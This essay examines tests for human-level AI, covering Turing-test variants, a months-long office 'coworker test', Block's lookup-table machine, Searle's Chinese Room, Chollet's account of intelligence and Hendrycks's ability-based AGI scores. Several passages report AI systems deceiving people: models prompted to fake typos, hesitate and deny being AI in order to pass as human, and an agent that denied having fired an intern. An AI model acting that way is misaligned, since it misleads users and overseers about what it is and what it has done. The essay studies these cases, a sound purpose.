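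Language models learn from text in a far more sophisticated way, but they still differ from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models the same instructions psychologists had given people, to list the properties, situations or associations that came to mind for abstract words. They sorted the answers into categories, such as bodily experience, emotion and word association, and compared the models' mix of categories for each word with people's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two groups of people would score about 0.97, but no model scored above 0.37. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models weren't reliably more human.

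The models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate how closely words related to things like colour, emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can use this kind of knowledge when asked but don't otherwise draw on it as people do.

This supports French's claim that questions can reveal a difference, but suggests that rating games are a poor way to do so. A judge would do better to ask for the first four things that come to mind on hearing "justice". Even then, the difference might be hard to see in one conversation, because the researchers measured it over hundreds of words. They also did not ask the models to pass as human. Zhang and colleagues' judges, who saw single word associations, did little better than guessing.

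A machine may not need a human life to close the gap. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on how easy a word is to picture was 0.26, and GPT-4's was 0.91. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and its agreement improved most on qualities connected with sight. OpenAI changed other things between the two models, so the images may not explain all of the improvement.

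Human lives also vary more than French's argument allows. People blind from birth can work out what animals look like, but *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) notes that their associations don't quite match those of sighted people, particularly for colour. A judge who relied on questions about colour might mistake a blind colleague for a machine. French also assumes that everyone in the game comes from the same culture, which is often untrue of a remote firm. If a judge asks staff in Lagos and Lima to rate "Flugly" as a name for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film, their answers will mostly depend on whether they have seen old American comedies.

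French's claim that judges can't exclude these questions is more convincing. Office work often raises them, for example when someone has to name a client's café or decide whether a joke belongs in a farewell card. But an employer can judge whether the answer is good instead of whether it is typically human, and the best name for the café may be one that hardly anybody would have thought of.

### Passing without the ability

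The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, rewarded programs for fooling judges. According to Hayes and Ford, one winner sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. After the first contest, Shieber concluded in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

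Typing errors are convincing because judges expect machines to be accurate. A persona can also help, by lowering the judge's expectations of the human. A judge who took Eugene Goostman for a Ukrainian schoolboy would forgive bad grammar and a good deal of ignorance. The young, introverted persona that doubled GPT-4.5's success rate in Jones and Bergen's experiment gave judges a similar reason to accept short, uninformative answers.

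In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested how much a persona could help a weak model pass as human. They used Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by current standards. Of 41 people who chatted with it one-on-one for two minutes, 28 recognised it as an AI. Another 41 chatted with the same model after it was prompted to make occasional typing errors, hesitate, change its mind and never admit to being an AI. Only 18 of them recognised it, although the prompt can't have made it much better at anything except seeming human. Everyone in this version of the test chatted with an AI, so the figures partly depend on how suspicious people were to begin with.

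In a harder version, the judge talked to the model and a human side by side for five minutes. The human tried to help the judge, and both earned a bonus if the judge was right. The model was identified by 22 of 31 judges when it had the persona and by 27 of 29 when it didn't. Rahimov and colleagues changed the format, the length and the pay together, so it isn't clear which change made the model easier to identify.

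Six months on the job would expose an AI's weaknesses more thoroughly, because colleagues who may forgive a new recruit's mistakes will be less patient if the same mistakes continue. Still, people put up with poor colleagues for years. If one of the five humans in the firm is vague and slow, an AI can pass by being equally vague and slow. Passing would then show only that the AI is about as able as the worst human colleagues would expect to find in the job.

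### If failure proves nothing

A machine might think but lose the imitation game because it thinks differently from a human. Turing called this objection "a very strong" one, but replied that it need not trouble us if someone builds a machine that plays the game well anyway. His reply treats the game as a sufficient test, and French agrees that any machine that passed would be intelligent. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Turing never established that being indistinguishable from a human is logically sufficient for thought.

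The coworker test can be defended in the same way, but it is of little use if nearly every capable AI fails it. Developers might build AGIs that do excellent office work but never pass because they truthfully say that they are AIs. French's argument implies that even an AI that lied skilfully about being human would fail, since *Peeking behind the screen* describes the Turing test as too hard for anything but a "carbon copy of ourselves".

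The reply also doesn't address the bottom-left cell of the table, where an incapable machine passes. Such a machine is a counterexample to the claim that passing is sufficient.

### If the judge sets real work

Turing expected judges to go beyond small talk. In one example, a judge asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet it has written, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The judge then suggests "a winter's day", and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing likened this kind of questioning to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands a subject or has only learned it by rote.

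Rahimov and colleagues would go further and have candidates place orders, prepare presentations and build websites. The human they are compared with could be an expert, such as a programmer. If the programmer can repair a faulty website and the machine can't, the judge has good reason to prefer the programmer, even if the machine makes excuses. It is hard to see how an AI could get through months of such work without being able to do it, unless it looked up every reply in an enormous table.

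Passing as human while doing real work is therefore much better evidence of ability, but a capable machine also has more chances to reveal itself by being too fast or too accurate.

The work would also provide most of the evidence. An examiner who had marked six months of an AI's bookkeeping would learn little more about that bookkeeping from the colleagues' vote. The vote could still reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to mark, such as failing to realise that a client is angry until the client says so, and this is an advantage over a fixed list of tasks as a test of AGI. But colleagues could report such weaknesses just as well if they knew from the start who the AIs were, as the searchers do in Shane Legg's proposal.

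### If the organisers hide the clues

Organisers can hide many clues that have nothing to do with ability. Jones and Bergen's software already delayed the AI's messages. In the firm of ten, a server could hold back quick replies and deliver nothing at night, and another program could rewrite everyone's messages in the same plain style. A rule against asking who is human would mean that an honest AI didn't have to lie. Rahimov and colleagues suggest letting both humans and AIs use the internet and other AIs, which would make an AI's wide knowledge less noticeable.

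If the organisers hide these clues, the AI can concentrate on the job and doesn't need the skills of Hayes and Ford's con artist to hide them itself.

Some of the clues that reveal whether a coworker is human also affect how well the work is done, though. Clients value a quick reply when a payment has just failed. A program that rewrites every message may remove the tact from a letter to a customer who is behind with the rent. It also can't remove all traces of human associations, because these affect people's choice of examples and jokes as well as their phrasing.

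Suppose the organisers managed to hide everything except the quality of the work. If the humans make mistakes in 3 per cent of invoices and the AIs in 0.1 per cent, then out of 1,000 invoices each human will get about 30 wrong and each AI about one. Colleagues asked to identify the humans will choose the workers who got about 30 wrong, so the AIs will fail the test because their work is better.

Masking alone therefore doesn't turn the coworker test into a performance test. The organisers would also have to ask the judges whether each colleague's work was good enough, instead of whether the colleague was human. The test would then be like an orchestral audition behind a screen, where the jury judges the playing and doesn't have to guess who is playing. It could keep the most useful features of the coworker test, which are its length, its varied work and judges who know the job well. The AI's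 work would still be compared with the humans' work, but the AI could pass even if everyone guessed that it was an AI.

### The Turing Trap

Some critics think imitation is a bad goal as well as a bad test. In *Moving beyond the Turing test*, French (2012) recommends that computers interact with humans instead of imitating them. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) is more concerned about imitation's effect on workers. He argues that employers can replace workers with machines that do the same work, and the workers then lose income and bargaining power. Employers still need workers if the machines help them do new things instead. He calls it the "Turing Trap" when wealth and power pass to the people who control the machines and everyone else loses the means to change this.

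Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and governments all put too much emphasis on replacing people with machines. Researchers who copy a human skill already know that the task is possible. Managers can put a machine into an existing process and easily measure what they save. In 2021, the US federal government's top tax rate was 37 per cent on income from work but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

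Copying human work may also be the less valuable goal. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had more leisure and cheaper clay pots, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours. Brynjolfsson wants to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for things humans can't do alone.

This criticism doesn't depend on whether a machine passes as human. A bookkeeping AI that tells everyone it is an AI can replace a bookkeeper just as well as one that hides it. The criticism therefore also applies to performance tests that use human work as the standard, including the test of human-level performance on all tasks.

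In *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb dispute the argument, saying that automating one person's skill can create opportunities for another. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years learning the city's streets. Digital maps now give anyone with a phone the same knowledge. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but people who could drive but didn't know the way can now do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

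Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's economic model has two tasks, one that needs a scarce skill and one that anybody can do. If AI takes over the skilled task and many unskilled workers are available, more people can do the job and total wages can rise. If all the available workers already have the skill, wages can fall, as Brynjolfsson fears. They add that computers and the internet, which gave people new abilities, increased inequality because educated workers benefited most. They leave open whether the case in which total wages rise will be typical of AI, and whether the owners of the technology will keep most of the gains.

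The hopeful case requires some task that people still do. An AI that did every task as well as a human would leave none, so the taxi example applies more to today's partial automation than to AGI. People might keep some work because machines were expensive or customers preferred humans, but the model doesn't include either possibility.

There is also little evidence that the Turing test itself steers research towards replacing workers. Brynjolfsson mainly describes incentives that would exist without it, since managers wanted to save on wages long before 1950. Hayes and Ford, who blamed the test for a great deal, thought that by 1995 hardly anyone would take seriously a researcher who said their immediate goal was to pass it. If developers adopted a performance test instead, they would no longer need machines that deceive people, but they would have just as much reason to replace workers.

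## Whether any test of behaviour can be enough

Performance tests and identification tests both look only at what a machine does, not how it works. Shieber uses two comparisons to explain why people disagree about whether this matters. A boy can fake a cold, because a cold is an infection and he can cough without one. But someone who has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian can't be faking fluency, since fluency is just the ability to talk like that. A long and varied test of behaviour should detect intelligence if it resembles fluency, but if it resembles a cold, a machine could show all the signs of intelligence without having whatever causes them in people.

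### A machine that looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Ned Block (1981), describes a machine that could imitate intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people.

Block gives the opposing view its best chance by leaving out human judges, who may be gullible or prejudiced against machines. On this view, something is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, including questions that nobody happens to ask. He then argues as follows:

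1. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A huge team of programmers could in principle list them all and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
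4. The machine therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type in the hour.
5. But all it does is search a list. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies is the programmers' own.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how the machine produces its replies.

Block's lookup-table method works for a test of any fixed length, and he extends it from conversation to robots. A robot's cameras and microphones can deliver only a finite number of distinguishable inputs in a given time, so a table could in principle list every sequence of sights and sounds with a suitable movement for each. If Block is right, even doing every task as well as a human doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

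Block supports the fifth step with a chess example. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other, but he is only copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Anyone who found this out would stop treating his games as evidence that he is intelligent.

Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies are too simple to count as intelligent. He thinks intelligence takes a certain "richness" of information processing, though he admits that he can't say exactly what this is. He doesn't require a machine to think as we do. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours.

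Some critics reject the fifth step or the conclusion Block draws from it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the machine is obviously unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, and an automatic procedure converted it into a table. The table would be an optimised version of the program, with the same replies but a shorter lifespan. Anyone who thought the program intelligent couldn't dismiss the table just because the part that searches it is simple. Block could answer that any thinking took place while the procedure was filling the table, not when the machine reads it.

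### How big the table would be

Suppose the judge can choose from only ten messages at each turn, and the machine stores one reply for every possible series of messages. It needs ten replies for the first turn, 100 for the second, 10⁸ for the eighth and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for the thousandth. A hundred million short replies would fit on a phone. But the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so by the eightieth turn the machine would have just one atom for each reply, even if it used all of them.

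Real judges have far more than ten messages to choose from. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test uses about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the judge writes half the sentences, storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ possibilities.

McDermott makes a more careful estimate by limiting the judge to 500 characters a message and mostly to the 10,000 most common words. The judge could still send about 10³⁶⁷ different messages. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is roughly the smallest meaningful distance in current physics). It doesn't have room to store a reply to every possible opening message, let alone to every possible conversation of 50 exchanges.

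Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone claims that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, one conceivable exception refutes the claim, even if nobody could build it. He also speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that current physics rules this out, because the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter can be divided.

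### What a pass rules out

Shieber uses these limits to estimate how long a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation. He generously assumes that each Planck-sized cube of space can store one bit, and rounds the total for the universe up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit of information, roughly doubling the number of plausible conversations. A memory of 10²⁰⁰ bits would therefore run out after about 670 letters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Doubling the memory would add one letter. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the machine would last only about 800 words.

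A memory the size of the universe would also be useless in a conversation, because a reply stored at the far end would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014) takes this delay into account in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*. According to the supplement, *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, the longest test a memorizing machine could pass then falls to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could pass a test of only 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words. In a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber writes that a test of a few seconds does not count as a Turing Test.

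The same calculation applies to language models. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough to cover every conversation of about 44 letters. So a model that does good work for a month can't be using Block's table. But it could have memorized answers to many common questions and do much worse on unusual ones. Passing the test rules out mere storage only if the machine couldn't predict the questions, which is why Shieber compares the test to an interactive proof.

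Shieber concedes Block's point that a machine with no intelligence could conceivably pass the test, just as a monkey at a typewriter could by luck. Passing is therefore sufficient for intelligence in practice, given the physics of our universe and a tiny chance of error, but not by definition. This concession matters to a philosopher who wants to know what intelligence is, though it makes no practical difference to someone deciding whether to trust an AI with the accounts.

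The argument also assumes that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people say, without an impossibly large memory, is intelligent. The calculation can't establish this. The limit on memory is a condition on how the machine works inside, and Block had already said that anyone who adds such a condition accepts his main point, that processing matters. Shieber answers that behaviour can show whether a machine meets the condition.

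Some of Block's other examples don't need an enormous table. One is a computer that imitates you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Block thinks it arguably calculates what you would say without thinking any of your thoughts. It might run for a decade as easily as for an hour, so a longer test wouldn't expose it. But many people would say that a complete simulation of a thinking person does think, and Shieber reports that Block later said a related example went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from memorization, and leaves open whether some other argument succeeds.

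### Why months of work strengthen the reply

An AI working in an office would receive far more messages than one taking an unrestricted Turing test, so a machine that relied on memorized replies would have to store a vast number of them, even though office messages are more predictable. If the AI in the firm of ten received just eight messages a day, each chosen from ten possibilities, after two working weeks it would need as many stored replies as there are atoms in the universe. After 125 working days, or about six months, it would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if every message were just "yes" or "no", 1,000 of them could come in about 10³⁰¹ different sequences.

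An office also makes it harder to avoid recent events. Block suggests that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who knows nothing of the past 25 years. That might work for an hour's chat, but someone with no recent knowledge couldn't do this month's invoices. Block's alternative is to reprogram the machine from time to time. But if the programmers read the firm's messages and write suitable replies, they are doing the job. Block distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions.

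According to McDermott, the argument also requires a time limit fixed in advance and judges who can't compare their conversations. If the same table is used for every conversation, two colleagues who send the same messages in the same order may notice that they get identical replies. The programmers could avoid this by making one table that covers everything all the colleagues might say, in every possible order. They would need such a table anyway, because a useful coworker has to remember what Ann said on Monday when it talks to Bob on Tuesday.

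Block thinks that a smaller table might be enough if the programmers added some tricks and had the machine imitate someone who was bored or easily distracted. In McDermott's example of such a trick, a judge says "My name is Pradeep", and the machine saves the name and uses the same set of replies for Pradeep, Fred and everyone else. McDermott argues that this kind of trick barely shrinks the table, and that anyone who found tricks powerful enough to shrink it sufficiently would be doing serious AI research. Distraction is also a less plausible excuse over six months, because the coworker still has to do tasks such as sending out invoices.

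A simple program can cheat using almost no memory. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters. An AI in the firm could similarly send Ann's question to Bob and give Ann his answer. Ann and Bob would probably discover the trick the first time they discussed the question on a call, which is another advantage of having judges who work together.

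### Searle's Chinese Room

Block's main example is an extremely simple program with an enormous memory, but the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no program, however sophisticated, can produce understanding just by running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts his thought experiment. An English speaker who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions, which tell him how to match and arrange the symbols by shape, and passes out the correct answers. The people outside think somebody in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word.

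Searle argued that a computer has nothing the man in the Chinese room lacks. Both manipulate symbols by rules about their form, so if following the rules doesn't make the man understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either. He was attacking "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", which only uses computers to simulate and study thought. Shieber's calculation doesn't answer this argument, because Searle's instruction book could be as compact as any real program.

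The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies. The systems reply, probably the best known, is that the man is one part of a larger system that includes the book and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and do all the work in his head, and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system, which understands things he doesn't.

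The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole that supports the systems reply. Suppose each of your neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese. You could still understand English and know no Chinese, so a whole can understand something that none of its parts understands. This shows that Searle can't conclude that the room doesn't understand Chinese just because the man in it doesn't, though the room may still understand nothing.

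The picture of a man with a book may also make the work seem much smaller than it is. If a program needed a trillion simple steps to choose each word, a man doing one step a second would take about 32,000 years per word. We may feel that nothing in the room understands because we are imagining a much simpler process.

The other replies change the example or question the standard of proof:

- The robot reply gives the computer cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the cameras would only supply more symbols.
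- The brain simulator reply has the program imitate the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered that this copies the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to cause thought.
- The combination reply puts a brain simulator in a robot and treats everything as one system. Searle agreed that we would naturally think such a robot had a mind, but said we would change our view if we learned how it worked.
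- The other minds reply is that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, and should treat machines the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, and not how we detect it.
- The many mansions reply is that future machines might have whatever causes understanding in brains. Searle accepted this, but said it abandons the claim that a program is enough.

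The other minds reply bears most directly on the coworker test, because colleagues have little evidence of each other's minds besides behaviour. But they also know that other humans have brains like theirs and learned to speak as they did. So it is reasonable to want more evidence from a machine than from a new human recruit, but not to ignore the machine's behaviour.

### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

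People often cite Block and Searle together as having shown that a machine could act intelligently "with nothing inside", which can mean that it lacks intelligence, understanding or consciousness. A bookkeeping AI shows intelligence if it can work out why the ledger is £90 out. It understands the word "invoice" if, to it, the word means a request for payment and isn't just a symbol that tends to appear near others. It is conscious if there is something it is like to be that AI, for example if it feels anything on finding the missing £90.

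Block's argument is about intelligence, while Searle's original argument was about understanding. By 2010, Searle was describing its conclusion in terms of consciousness and "intentionality", the property of being about something, as a wish for chocolate is about chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone might think a program could understand language without being conscious, and a robot might be about as conscious as a dog yet understand no language.

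Months of solving unfamiliar problems by an AI would be strong evidence of intelligence in Block's sense, since Shieber's calculation rules out the memorizing machine. They would be some evidence of understanding, at least for anyone who thinks that understanding a word is mostly a matter of using it correctly and acting on it. They would be much weaker evidence of consciousness, because an AI that has learned from human writing can describe joy or boredom whether or not it feels anything.

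### Capabilities, not processes

Morris and colleagues avoid these disputes by defining AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI therefore doesn't have to be conscious, or to think or understand as humans do. They chose this definition partly because scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could apply a definition that required it. They also think a machine's effects on the world depend more on what it can do than on whether it thinks.

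If the Chinese Room did enough cognitive tasks well enough, it would be an AGI by this definition, even if nothing in it understood Chinese. So would Block's machine, if anyone could build one with a big enough lookup table. Searle and Block argue that behaviour alone doesn't show that a system has a mind. The definition doesn't claim that it does, so even if they are right, their arguments give an examiner no reason to deny that such a system is an AGI.

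The principle also applies to learning. Morris and colleagues require an AGI to be able to learn new tasks and to ask a human for help when needed, but treat these as further capabilities. An examiner can teach the AI to use a new accounting package and check whether it then does the accounts correctly, without deciding whether it has "really" learned.

A behavioural definition of AGI leaves out much of what people have wanted the term to cover. For Searle, a system that understands nothing has no mind, however useful it is. The definition also omits the self-understanding in Goertzel's older description of AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet would object that skill at many tasks isn't the same as the ability to learn new ones efficiently. Because the definition doesn't require consciousness, we can't tell just from knowing that a system is an AGI whether mistreating it could harm it.

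Processes also matter as evidence of capability, even if the definition leaves them out. Suppose an AI has closed the accounts correctly for 50 clients, and engineers then discover that it recognised all 50 from its training data. The examiner should expect trouble with the fifty-first, although the AI hasn't yet made a mistake. Morris and colleagues suggest in a footnote that progress in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, may make it possible to measure processes, and that future definitions of AGI might use such measures.

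## What "all tasks" has to cover

If AGI is a matter of capability alone, the claim that human-level performance on every task is enough for it becomes a short argument:

1. This AI does every task as well as a human.
2. Anything that does every task as well as a human has the breadth of human ability.
3. An AI with the breadth of human ability is an AGI.
4. So this AI is an AGI.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Few people will object to the third, which is roughly what AGI usually means, although Goertzel's early description also required self-understanding. The first two are hard to defend together. If "every task" means a short list, an examiner can show that the AI does them all, but the AI might be unable to do anything else. If it means everything people do, an AI that does it all surely has the breadth of human ability, but nobody may ever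 be able to show that an AI does.

### Which tasks count

An examiner can get to the end of a fixed list of tasks, but developers can also prepare for it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) mentions Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions, where the winning models are often too specialised to use on real versions of the same problem.

Most definitions of AGI therefore refer to a category of tasks. Legg's category is the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer quoted in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, similarly refers to "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do". It isn't obvious where this category ends. Planning an operation is a cognitive task, but a surgeon who finds unexpected bleeding has to think while doing the physical work of cutting.

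Remote work, the category that Aschenbrenner and D'Angelo use, is more clearly defined. It covers whatever people are paid to do through a computer, including expert work that most people could never do. But it leaves out a lot of unpaid thinking, such as following the plot of a film or working out why a friend has gone quiet.

The widest category includes physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked when machines would do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, which would include wiring a house. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out movement and touch because it aims to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. An examiner could separate mental ability from hardware by giving a person and an AI the same remote-controlled robot. If the person can wire a house with it and the AI can't,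 the robot's hardware doesn't explain the AI's failure.

Even the widest category of tasks needs an exception. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to ignore any part of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. Without such an exception, no machine could qualify, because some roles, such as being a grandmother, require being human.

The exception also affects how the task test relates to the coworker test. Nearly everyone can seem human to their colleagues without trying. If seeming human counts as a task, an AI that fails the coworker test also fails the task test. If examiners leave it out, an AI could do every task on their list even though its colleagues can easily tell it is an AI.

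### Buying skill

Chollet's main objection would apply even to a very long list of tasks. How well a system does a task depends on what its designers built into it and how much it practiced, as well as on its intelligence. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a particular task, and that skill says little about how well it would do anything else.

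Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that could have gone into learning many other things. A chess program may not have learned this way, and it may have no intelligence of its own even though the people who worked out how to build it used a great deal. Chollet thinks this explains why, once a machine can do a task, critics so often decide that the task didn't need intelligence after all.

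Suppose two bookkeeping AIs both get 98 per cent of entries right, but one trained on ten million ledgers, while the other read a textbook and practised on 50. An employer whose ledgers never change has no reason to prefer either, and Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when people want nothing else from the system. But suppose the government then introduces a new tax form, and only a few hundred businesses have filled it in so far. The second AI can already learn the form, because it needs only 50 examples, but the first can't, because it needs ten million.

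Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The measure adjusts for how much the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far each task differs from what it had met before. By this definition the second bookkeeper is more intelligent, even though the two scored equally on the old ledgers.

One reply is that learning a new task is itself a task, which people do whenever they change jobs. An AI that did every task as well as a human would therefore have to learn the new tax form as well as a human does. Chollet himself says that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

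The reply works only if "every task" includes tasks that don't exist yet. In 1985 nobody could have trained an AI to design websites, but many people working then later learned how. An AI that had every skill of 1985 but couldn't learn new ones would have passed a complete test that year and failed one ten years later.

Examiners would also have to measure how quickly the AI learns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* justifies counting the moves an AI makes in an unfamiliar game on the grounds that a score for finishing wouldn't show how efficiently the AI learned to play.

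People and language models are hard to compare fairly as learners because they start with different experience. A call-centre trainee has been talking to people for at least 18 years, and a language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet would adjust for this prior experience, and he designed the puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to require only knowledge close to what humans are born with. An employer would probably give the trainee and the model the same three days of training and see which could take calls on the fourth.

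The employer's comparison seems good enough for deciding whether an AI has the breadth of human ability. If the AI keeps learning new work as fast as people do, it hardly matters that the AI started with a huge store of text. But the examiner has to choose work that is new to the AI. A model that has read thousands of call-centre manuals may learn that job in minutes and then struggle with one that nobody has written about.

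### Testing the abilities underneath

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, tests ten broad abilities and relies less on samples of everyday work. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and an AI needs all 100 to count as an AGI. The table gives an example of each ability and the points that two OpenAI models received.

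| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Working out a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and available flights | 0 | 7 |
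| Working memory | Putting a few invented words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Hearing whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Highlighting every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
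| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only these two models in August 2026. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so the 57 per cent figure describes AI in 2025, not current AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors test abilities separately because an AI can often use a strength to cover for a weakness. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, an AI that can't store new memories may keep a project's whole history in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. An AI that misremembers facts may look them up instead. An examiner who saw only the finished work might credit either of them with a good memory. Hendrycks's team expects the first workaround to fail on projects that need days or weeks of accumulated information. Ratliff's agents kept their memories in a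 running document, and one of them failed in roughly this way when it denied having fired the intern.

But people use workarounds too. A bookkeeper with a poor memory can still do the job by writing everything down. If an AI's workaround fails on long projects, a task test that includes long projects will reveal the weakness. If the workaround never fails, it is hard to see what human ability the AI lacks. Testing abilities separately is still useful, because an afternoon of testing can reveal a weakness that might take a month to show up in the work.

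Requiring every one of these abilities for AGI is less convincing. GPT-5 lost seven of the ten points for speed, some of them on tests of reaction time and of moving a mouse pointer quickly. An AI could be slow at both and still run a firm's accounts. The theory describes how abilities vary among people, and nobody knows whether a machine's abilities have to divide up in the same way.

Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that the total can also mislead. An AI with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent, even though it would remember nothing from one day to the next. They compare a mind to an engine, which is only as good as its weakest parts, yet they add the scores together. If they multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5's total would be zero, because at least one of its scores is zero. They recommend publishing all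 ten scores alongside the total.

Todd doubts that even a score of 100 per cent would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to write a test for. Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn that the knowledge tests are selective and the examples specific to English. But a full score requires mastery of everything tested, which is more than a degree requires, and many graduates would presumably fall short of it. A full score may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

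### Do tasks add up to a job?

A bookkeeper's tasks include entering receipts, chasing late payments and filling in tax forms. The job also involves noticing that a supplier has billed twice, deciding whether to bother the owner about it, and taking the blame if the accounts are wrong. The tasks change as the business changes, and often nobody writes the new ones down.

Small error rates matter much more over a whole job than in a single task. If an AI does each task correctly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of getting 20 tasks in a row right. At 99 per cent accuracy per task, the chance is 82 per cent.

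| Success on each task | 5 tasks all right | 20 tasks all right | 100 tasks all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

These figures assume that nobody corrects mistakes. If the AI caught and fixed nine in ten of its own mistakes, its success rate would rise from 95 to 99.5 per cent, and it would get 20 tasks in a row right 90 per cent of the time. Checking one's own work may therefore matter more than almost any other task, and it is easy to leave off a list of tasks.

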